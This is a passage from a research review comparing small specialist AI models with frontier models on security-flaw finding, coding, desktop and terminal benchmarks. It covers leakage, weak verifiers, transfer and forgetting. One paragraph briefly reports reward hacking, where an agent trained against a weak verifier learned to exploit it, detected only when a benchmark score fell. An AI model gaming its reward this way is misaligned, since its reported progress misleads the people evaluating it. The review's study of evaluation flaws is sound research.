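Computer security provided the hardest test of the idea that a good system can replace a strong model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws and could write working attacks.

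Within two days, Fort (2026) argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of the work of finding security flaws does not need such a model. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI product that finds and fixes these flaws, so AISLE gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. The argument still deserves attention because AISLE published its prompts and the models' answers.

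AISLE took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler one in another system, OpenBSD. It gave eight general models the relevant piece of code with some explanation and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120B fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, though Kimi K2 partly did.

Fort calls the models small and cheap, but GPT-OSS-120B is small only in its number of active parameters, and Kimi K2 is even larger. GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B all missed the key points of the subtler flaw, and Qwen3-32B classified the code as secure. So the test supports the claim about small models only for the easier flaw.

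A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the developers had fixed it. Fort reran six of the models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported one in 12 of 18 runs on the patched code. The usefulness of such a report depends on the ratio

L = share of flawed code reported / share of patched code reported

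which is 1 / 0.67 = 1.5 here. A report from these models therefore multiplies the odds that the code has the flaw by only 1.5. GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, with no mistakes on either version. Fort concedes that the prompt probably pushed the models towards reporting something.

### Semgrep's attempt without the narrowing

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) makes a stronger objection to the prompts. It argues that AISLE described how the flaws work in such detail that the models only had to confirm them, which is much easier than discovering them.

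Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. In 80 attempts, no model gave a fully correct answer, and only three attempts named the right function as the main problem. This was easier than a real search because the models already had the right file.

When Semgrep supplied only the function with the FreeBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in all eight attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus found it in six. The subtler flaw was still hard, and Claude gave a complete answer in one of eight attempts.

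Semgrep's results rule out the popular reading of AISLE's test, that anyone could have pointed a cheap model at the code and found what Mythos found. They don't contradict Fort's narrower claim, because they also show that success depends heavily on picking out the right piece of code. The two tests also shared only one model, DeepSeek R1. Semgrep also has a commercial interest, since it recommends pairing language models with the kind of conventional filtering software it sells.

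### Scanning a whole codebase with cheap models

AISLE responded by automating the narrowing. *System Over Model* (Fort, 2026) describes nano-analyzer, a short program that sends every file in a codebase through the same three steps. First, a model writes a briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it. In a second request, the model uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw several times, with the ability to search the rest of the code, and the program makes a final request to decide whether to keep the flaw.

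No model in this pipeline chooses where to look or what to do next. The default model, GPT-5.4 nano, is the smallest OpenAI offers. It often failed to follow a simple output format, so a large part of the program is code for interpreting its replies.

Fort tested the pipeline on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Three of the models were also in the earlier test on isolated code, so their results show what the pipeline changed.

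| Model | Found the flaw: isolated code | Found the flaw: pipeline | Cleared the patched version: isolated code | Cleared the patched version: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The pipeline missed the flaw more often but raised far fewer false alarms. For these three models, L rises from 2.25 to 6, but this is a rough estimate from nine runs of each kind. The result partly answers Semgrep's objection, since the models no longer received the relevant function or a description of the flaw.

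Fort then ran GPT-5.4 nano over about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. At this scale, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce 350 false alarms. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE ranked them, examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants, and reported several as real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the project's security team was investigating another that appears to be 26 years old. The scans and model tests cost less than $100 in model fees.

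This is good evidence that cheap models can find some real flaws without anyone telling them where to look, but weaker evidence that they can replace a frontier model. Fort does not claim the pipeline found the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and says it would probably miss many of the flaws AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

The pipeline also relies on general ability before and after the models run. Security experts chose the steps and wrote prompts that list common types of flaw in C and C++ code, and people and coding assistants later sorted real flaws from false ones. The models themselves were ordinary general models, with no reinforcement learning for this work. Specialist models might do better at individual steps, although Cisco's Antares still scores low at picking out vulnerable files.

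### What the curl findings add

The dispute continued over curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, a Mythos scan of curl reported five flaws as confirmed, but curl's developers accepted only one, of low severity. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, notes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that many people attributed the low number to curl being one of the most closely examined programs in the world.

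That explanation soon looked incomplete. The Mythos scan prompted others to look for flaws in curl, and according to SecurityWeek, a later release fixed 18, the most in any curl update. AISLE announced in *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl* (2026) that it had found six of them. By September, AISLE (2026) counted 17 curl flaws that it had found, most of them after the scan.

Mythos missed real flaws that other tools and people could find. But the comparison is uneven, because AISLE had already been working on curl for months, while the count for Mythos comes from a single scan. It is also weak evidence about small models, because AISLE's main product is much more elaborate than nano-analyzer, and Fort says that AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

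In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* (2026), Fort adds that the product can run on models that security professionals have fine-tuned from open ones. The best evidence in the piece is AISLE's record on OpenSSL, where it found 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three releases from September 2025 to April 2026. Fort claims to match Mythos only at finding flaws, not at turning them into working attacks, and accepts that Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general.

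## Do the scores survive new tests?

A specialist can match a larger model on a benchmark without being as good at the work. This can happen in four ways, and each needs a different check.

| Problem | How it misleads | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The model saw test tasks or answers in training, or can look them up during the test | Use tasks newer than the model, or disguise the old ones |
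| Training shaped like the test | The model practised the benchmark's programs and formats, though not its exact tasks | Test the same skill on tasks that other people built |
| Weak verifiers | The check accepts wrong results | Write stricter checks and regrade the successes |
| Unequal comparison | The larger model had a different harness or fewer attempts, or is out of date | Run all the models under the same conditions and include a current frontier model |

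A lower score on a new test doesn't prove that any of these happened, because the new test may be harder. A useful comparison is a general model that scored about the same as the specialist on the old test. If both scores fall equally, the specialist's training probably didn't cause the drop.

### A thousand new desktop tasks

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 1,000 new tasks in 33 desktop programs. For each program, an AI agent first wrote a checker that reads the program's internal state, such as the contents of a spreadsheet cell. The task generator then proposed realistic goals, and the researchers favored those in the upper half of the generator's difficulty scale. Tasks have 6.9 checks on average, and an agent must pass all of a task's checks to succeed.

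| Model | Kind | OSWorld-Verified | New tasks | Share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | general | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | general | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | general | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | specialist | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |
| EvoCUA-8B | specialist | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |
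| Qwen3.5-9B | general | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% |

The two specialists' scores fell sharply, while GPT-5.4's fell by less than 7 points. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the small models generalize poorly from one benchmark to another. The obvious explanation is that their developers trained them too closely on tasks like OSWorld's.

But Qwen3.5-9B, which had no extra training for desktop work, fell by 34 points, almost as much as EvoCUA-8B, which fell by 35 and still led it by 3 points. Harder tasks could produce this pattern without overfitting. Suppose a task has seven independent checks. An agent that passes each with probability 0.95 completes the task 70% of the time (0.95⁷), while one that passes each with probability 0.70 completes it only 8% of the time. Real failures are not independent, since EvoCUA-8B passes 38% of checks and still completes 11% of tasks, but weaker models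 lose much more than stronger ones when every check has to pass.

A straight line through the two Qwen models' results predicts that a model with GUI-OWL-1.5-8B's OSWorld score would get about 26% on the new tasks, but GUI-OWL-1.5-8B scored 5.7%. The same line predicts about 15% for EvoCUA-8B, or 7% if its true OSWorld score is the 41.3% that Du and colleagues measured. EvoCUA-8B scored 10.9%, which is between the two predictions. So there is some evidence of overfitting for GUI-OWL-1.5-8B and little for EvoCUA-8B.

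A line drawn through only two models is weak evidence, though. The OSWorld scores are also published figures rather than reruns, so part of GUI-OWL-1.5-8B's fall may come from an unfamiliar set-up. It averaged 74 steps per task, the most of any model, and may often have run out of steps. If Alibaba included OSWorld-like tasks in Qwen's general training, the comparison would also miss any overfitting that all three small models share.

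Whatever the cause, GUI-OWL-1.5-8B trailed the larger Qwen3.5-27B by only 4 points on OSWorld but by 27 points on the new tasks.

### What models remember of SWE-bench

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 popular Python projects whose bug reports and fixes are public. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a bug report and the name of the repository and asked which file needed changing. Models named the right file on up to 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on at most 53% of tasks from other popular projects. General knowledge of well-known code probably explains a lot of the 76%, since even 53% is high, but it doesn't easily explain the 23-point difference.

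*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's announcement that it was giving up the benchmark, provides more direct evidence. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix, including the line numbers. Anthropic kept the benchmark, but its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening the tasks for signs of memorization and leaving out those it flagged, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

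Memorization is especially useful when the tests are too strict. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. A correct fix that uses any other name fails, but a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the name. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a score much above 84% may reflect memorization more than skill.

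In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiarity helps by disguising each repository without changing what the code does. They renamed files, functions and classes (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered definitions, rewrote the code near the bug and reworded the bug report.

| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Change in actions per task |
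|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | +62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | +76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | +116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | +81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | +8% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the bug report made little difference. In one Django task, the agent reached the same fix in both repositories, but it took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one.

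The last row of the table is a control. If the disguise simply made the work harder, it should also have hurt GPT-5.4-mini's performance on the new tasks. The unchanged score is weak evidence, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks and a proportional drop would have been four or five tasks. The number of actions is more convincing, since it rose by 76% on the old tasks and only 8% on the new ones.

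*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates which fixes were in a model's training data. It flags a task if the model can complete rare snippets from the repository word for word and the fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. Removing the flagged tasks lowered the top ten submissions' scores on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% of their original value. The effect shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better generalization. The remaining tasks may also be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

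These two studies measure different things, so their findings about recent models need not conflict. A model might rarely recall a specific fix and still benefit from familiarity with Django's code. That familiarity is useful to anyone who works on Django, but it makes the score overstate how well the model would do on a company's private code.

None of these studies tested the small specialists. A specialist inherits whatever test material its base model memorized, and the larger model it is compared with may have memorized more or less. When a study reports that the two perform equally well, leakage could therefore have favored either one.

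### Small models on fresh software tasks

SWE-rebench is a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues. *SWE-rebench* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes running every model with the same prompts and simple harness and marking results that leakage may have affected.

Golubev and colleagues tested their 72-billion-parameter specialist on tasks from two months that they had kept out of its training.

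| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, the base model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Finished specialist | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.6% | 36.8% | 31.5% |

The specialist still matched DeepSeek-V3-0324 in both months. Training raised its score by 20.5 points on the May tasks and 17.1 on the June tasks, less than the 27.6 points it added on SWE-bench Verified. The last stage of training added 3.3 points on Verified but no clear gain on the newer tasks. The researchers used 50 Verified tasks to follow the model's progress, which may explain that difference. Chance could also explain it, because each month had only about 40 tasks, judging from the scores.

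This test protects well against leaked answers but less well against the effects of training on similar tasks. The researchers also took their training tasks from SWE-rebench, so the new tasks came from the same pipeline as the ones the model had practised on.

A SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard based on 57 tasks from early 2026 includes Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model that Mistral trained for coding agents. It does not list DeepSWE-Preview or SERA-32B. The Verified scores below come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified (generic score)*, a collection of published results, except for MiniMax-M2.5's score, which comes from the FrogNano tests.

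| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, one attempt | SWE-rebench, at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2, 24B | 68.0% | 38.9% | 63.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 31B | 59.2% | 34.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72.4% | 58.9% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66.5% | 54.6% | 63.2% |

Devstral Small 2 scores about the same as MiniMax-M2.5, a much larger model, on Verified, but almost 16 points lower on the new tasks. Its result in the last column suggests that it can solve about as many of these tasks as MiniMax-M2.5, but less reliably. Size alone can't explain the gap, because Qwen3.5-27B, a general model only slightly larger than Devstral, held up about as well as MiniMax-M2.5.

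The comparison is rough. The Verified scores come from different harnesses, and with only 57 tasks, each new score has a sampling error of more than 6 points. Qwen3.5-27B also came out at about the same time as the tasks, while Devstral Small 2 is slightly older. Still, the table is a good reason not to conclude from SWE-bench Verified alone that the models are on par.

Fresh tasks don't remove every kind of leak, because a new issue can contain its own solution as easily as an old one. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual review in which 32.67% of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments contained the solution.

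### Wrong answers that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) regraded patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. They looked for relevant code that the tests never ran, and they generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. This gave them stricter tests for half of the 500 tasks. One in five patches that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

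The change in ranking matters more for parity than the lower scores do. If every agent had the same share of wrong patches, agents that were tied would stay tied. Since the shares differ, a tie under weak tests may hide a real difference.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and the company has withdrawn its recommendation. Most of the flaws make correct solutions fail, but human reviewers judged the tests for 9.4% of all tasks too weak. The FrogNano and Arctic-SWE models' scores on this benchmark could therefore be too low or too high.

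For desktop tasks, Wei and colleagues had people grade 120 attempts and compared their verdicts with those of two automatic methods. Programs that read the software's internal state matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, and a language model that judged from screenshots and the record of actions matched it on 95. The model missed small mistakes, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells. The web agents' scores also come from model judges, so they warrant some caution, although those judges graded different tasks.

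The checker programs needed correcting too. In 450 trial runs on easier tasks, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements to checker errors, and an automatic process repaired 68 of them.

A weak verifier does more damage in training than in testing, because training makes the agent repeat whatever earned the reward. This reward hacking can look like progress if the benchmark's tests have the same gaps as the verifier. Yang and colleagues could detect reward hacking in their web agent only because its benchmark score fell.

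Better training verifiers also seem to raise scores on outside tests. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one flaw in more than 60% of Tmax's environments, compared with over 90% in Ivison and colleagues' own audit. Both audits relied on model judgments, so the true share is uncertain. Yao and colleagues kept about 3,500 environments that passed their review and GPT-5.4 solved in at least one of two attempts. With under 30% of the original environments, their method produced 30% larger gains on average on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They also penalized agents for repeating steps that yielded nothing new, so the larger gains may not come entirely from better verifiers.

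### Rewording requests and looking up answers

A simple way to retest function calling is to reword the request and add functions similar to the right one. For the currency example, the user might ask what 200 euros would be worth in Tokyo, and the list might gain a function that converts units of length. A model that reads the descriptions should still call convert_currency, while one that has learned to match familiar phrases may not. The retest also needs a new answer key, because an added function that looks up exchange rates, for example, could be a second correct choice that the old key would count as wrong.

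The four-task conversations described earlier are also a retest, since they come from a different benchmark than the Berkeley leaderboard. In them, the two specialists kept up with Claude Sonnet 4 only on tasks that needed a single tool, where the case for small models was already strongest.

Benchmark questions often end up on public websites, sometimes with their answers, so an agent that searches for a question's wording may find the answer during the test even if it wasn't in the training data. Developers can search the agent's logs for pages that contain the question, block those pages, and run the test again. Coding benchmarks face the same risk when agents have web access. SWE-rebench turns off web search in Claude Code and Codex, and its team checked another agent's runs by hand because that agent had no setting to turn it off.

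Leaked answers would probably raise the scores of all the research agents, so they affect comparisons between agents less than the scores themselves. They could still favor an agent like DR-Tulu2-4B, whose long searches give it many chances to find a leaked page, but its results show no sign of this. It scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus, where it searched a fixed collection, than on BrowseComp, where it searched the live web. If it depended on leaked pages, it should have scored higher on the live web, though a fixed collection may also be easier to search.

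### The same model under different conditions

Scores can depend heavily on the harness, as several earlier cases showed, and the organizations that run the benchmarks report the same problem. In February 2026, Epoch AI reported that models scored significantly higher on *SWE-bench Verified* after it made a major upgrade to its harness, environments and token limits. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its harness are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 uses tool calls and version 1 reads commands from the model's text. On 343 of the OpenComputer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0% of the time when it worked through the screen and 67.2% when it used the command line.

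The usual remedy is to give every model the same harness, but this can also be unfair. Wei and colleagues had to ask Gemini 3 Flash to write its actions in a format designed for Qwen models, and Gemini scored only 16.4%. A specialist trained in one harness may do just as badly in another. The fairest approach is to run each model in both a common harness and the one that suits it best, with the same number of attempts. A specialist that matches other models only in its own harness may still be useful, but any claim that it matches them should name that harness.

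### What a sound claim of parity needs

A new test should use tasks that are newer than all the models tested and written by people who did not build the training tasks. Its makers should have checked the verifier against deliberately wrong answers, and they should also run the test on the base model and a current frontier model. Epoch AI describes a benchmark that meets several of these conditions, Datacurve's DeepSWE (unrelated to the DeepSWE-Preview model). Its 113 tasks are original, so no public fix exists, and its hand-written verifiers check how the software behaves rather than how the agent wrote it. Each model attempts every task four times without internet access.

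The test also has to be large enough. If two models each succeed about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between them, at 95% confidence, is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of tasks, with one attempt at each. This is 18 points for 57 tasks, 6 points for 500 and 4 points for 1,000. Testing both models on the same tasks narrows the margin somewhat, because they tend to fail on the same ones. But a tie on a few dozen tasks is compatible with a large difference in skill.

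Golubev and colleagues come close to this standard, with fresh tasks, a shared harness and ten runs per model, but their specialist has 72 billion parameters. Among the small models, PrivEsc-LLM 4B comes nearest, because its developers guarded against leakage, success was a matter of fact rather than judgment, and a recent frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7, was tested on the same machines. The test is small, but it shows that the specialist matched Claude only on the classes of weakness it had trained on, and fell short on the one withheld from training.

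## What carries over outside the training domain, and what is lost

PrivEsc-LLM 4B mostly failed on a class of weakness that it had not been trained on, while DR-Tulu2-4B improved on research subjects outside its training. Each result covers one kind of change from the training conditions. The gains from training shrink by different amounts depending on whether the agent faces harder tasks of a familiar kind, a new harness, much longer tasks or a different kind of work.

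### Harder tasks and new harnesses

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text-based settings, including a simulated online shop called WebShop. In one experiment, they split each setting's tasks into easy and hard ones and trained on only one group. Training on WebShop's easy tasks raised the 7B model's score on the hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5, while training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4. Transfer was weaker in SearchQA, where the agent answers factual questions with a search engine. Training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, while training on hard questions raised it to 27.0.

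The best evidence on changing the harness comes from Tmax, in which Ivison and colleagues trained their 9B agent in one harness and tested it on Terminal-Bench Lite in four.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

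Outside its training harness, the agent kept between 50% and 85% of its gain from training. It gained least in Terminus-2, where it has to send raw keystrokes. The mini-SWE-agent result is the least informative, because the training harness is based on mini-SWE-agent. Still, the agent clearly learned more than the format of a single harness. In OpenHands and Terminus-2, the trained agent scored lower than the untrained model did in the training harness, so an unsuitable harness can lower the score by more than training raises it.

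The agent also improved on other tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%, though this task is close to its training, which included software work. On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. Ivison and colleagues observed that the trained agent had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems, which the base model had not. They report no score for the trained agent without a terminal, so the gain may come more from better tool use than from better mathematics.

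### Longer tasks

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and four universities trained a larger model, with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active at a time. The model first imitated recordings of successful attempts, then practised on 15,000 command-line tasks. Its reward was the number of checks it passed on each task, on a scale fixed for the whole run, so an attempt that met most of the requirements still received some reward. The model made one attempt per task, and a second model estimated how much reward to expect, as in PPO. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward did worse than imitation alone, but it also used different tasks (Tmax's) and skipped the imitation stage.

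| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, the base model | 43.8% | 20.0% | 18.9 |
| After imitation | 49.4% | 28.3% | 23.6 |
| T1, after reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 38.0% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | – | 37.3 |

The long-horizon test has 46 tasks and gives partial credit, so its scores are average credit rather than the share of tasks solved. Reinforcement learning added 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 4.3 on the long-horizon test. T1 scored 12.5 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 9.4 points lower on the long-horizon test.

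Both comparisons have flaws. T1, unlike Claude, was trained in the harness used for the test. The researchers also tested checkpoints on the benchmark every ten steps, and 64.0% is the best result. The long-horizon figures may come from different harnesses, since the paper lists the same GPT-5.4 score under two of them. Even so, a reversal this large is a good reason not to infer skill at long tasks from a score on shorter ones.

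Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the agent more persistent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it took three times as many turns per task as it did after imitation training. On six tasks that it failed, it used 164 to 473 turns and ran out of time. GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 turns on the same tasks, though it had more context and was allowed to reason at length. Extra turns help only if the agent can tell when an approach is failing.

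### Habits and skills

Yao and colleagues propose that command-line training transfers because reinforcement learning shapes habits that span many steps, such as looking around before acting or dropping an approach that isn't working. In their account, general training and imitation supply the skills for single steps, such as writing a valid search command. The habits are then useful in any domain where the model already has the skills.

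Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 skills appeared in an 8B agent's attempts at 589 tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that had tended to appear together still did (a correlation of 0.83), but the agent now combined them differently from task to task. They then tried to predict which attempts had succeeded. Given one success and one failure, a predictor based on 12 features of the agent's habits picked the success 74% of the time, while one based on which skills appeared did so about 55% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

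This is suggestive, but habits can be symptoms of success or failure as well as causes. A stuck agent will repeat itself, whatever got it stuck. Successful agents tended to check their work before finishing, but when Yao and colleagues rewarded checking in another experiment, the agent checked more and its scores did not improve, although penalizing repetition did help.

Yao and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training one agent on about 800 tasks from only two of their eight task domains, debugging and system administration. The agent also improved on tasks from domains it had not practised, including data handling and numerical work. However, the tasks in all eight domains use the same terminal and come from the same generator, so the result shows transfer only within command-line work.

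The model also needs to learn a broad range of skills before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues trained one model to imitate 13,600 recordings covering a narrow range of skills, and another to imitate 13,600 covering a wide range. The two models scored about the same at first, but after identical reinforcement learning the one trained on the wider range was well ahead.

### From one kind of agent work to another

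Transfer is much weaker when the whole setting changes. Xi and colleagues trained a separate 7B model in each of five settings and tested every model in all five. The settings were the shop, the search task, a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). Bold marks the setting in which each model trained.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
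|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The average gain was 41 points in the training setting and 3.4 points elsewhere. The largest gain elsewhere, from SearchQA to WebShop, makes sense because both require good search queries. The largest loss was from BabyAI to WebShop. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop does not provide.

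Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got a worse result with Llama-3.1-8B in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They first gave the model some ability in four settings, mostly through imitation, then trained it in one and tested it in the other three. All 12 scores outside the training setting fell, by 4.4 points on average. Training in ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score by 8 points, whereas it had raised it by 6 in Xi and colleagues' study. The choice of base model may explain the difference. Llama had almost no success in WebShop before this initial training, so it may have lost an ability it had only just learned.

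Liu, Guan and colleagues also found a simple way to limit the damage: adding irrelevant details to what the agent sees in about half of its training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the text might mention that the wall is blue. For the agent trained in WebShop, this raised the average score in the other three settings from 13.3 to 17.7, almost back to the 18.0 it had before reinforcement learning. Less realistic training tasks sometimes preserved more skill than realistic ones. Practice at Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, preserved more skill in a simulated laboratory than practice at realistic household chores did.

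### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the task equally well. They tested the language models on six older benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

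The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on one close to what the model already did because it trains on the model's own answers. SFT moves the model towards whatever the recordings contain, even if that is far from what it did before.

Shenfeld and colleagues measure the distance by KL divergence, which is large when the trained model gives low probability to answers that the original model often gave. For one prompt it is

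KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over prompts from the new task.

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C.

| Model | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL from the original |
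|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| After SFT on recordings that always give B | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.19 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the SFT model has changed much more, because it has almost stopped giving the answer it used to prefer.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on an image network small enough that they could run many variants to completion. The network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, recognizing clothes, compared with 71% in the language models.

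For the small network, they could calculate which correct labels lay closest to its original behavior. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers it trains on rather than from the algorithm. A simplified version of reinforcement learning that learned only from the model's successes caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. If this holds for agents, a specialist that imitates its own successful attempts, as Golubev and colleagues' agent did in its first training stage, should forget less than one that imitates a stronger teacher.

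### Challenges to the explanation

Later studies mostly find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they differ on why. *GFT* (2026) found the same pattern in a small mathematics model, with SFT producing both the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more of the old ability than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and compared SFT with a method in which a teacher corrects the student's own attempts. The two methods moved the model almost equally far, but it kept 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after the other method. Distance therefore can't fully explain the difference in forgetting, though in both of these last two studies, training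 on the model's own outputs preserved more of its earlier ability.

The results of SFT also vary a lot with the choice of teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used recordings from a Qwen model to train another Qwen model and a Gemma model, and the Gemma model lost abilities across a much wider range of tasks. On one science benchmark outside the training domain, the Qwen model trained by SFT even scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

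The most serious challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They suspected that earlier studies had made forgetting look mild by using old benchmarks that the models already knew well. So they trained a 4-billion-parameter image-and-text model on five recent tasks in succession, including medical questions and financial charts, then tested it on 11 outside benchmarks.

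| Training | Average on 11 outside benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5 |
| SFT | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 53.1 |
| GRPO variant called GSPO | 50.9 |
| CPO, their own method | 64.3 |

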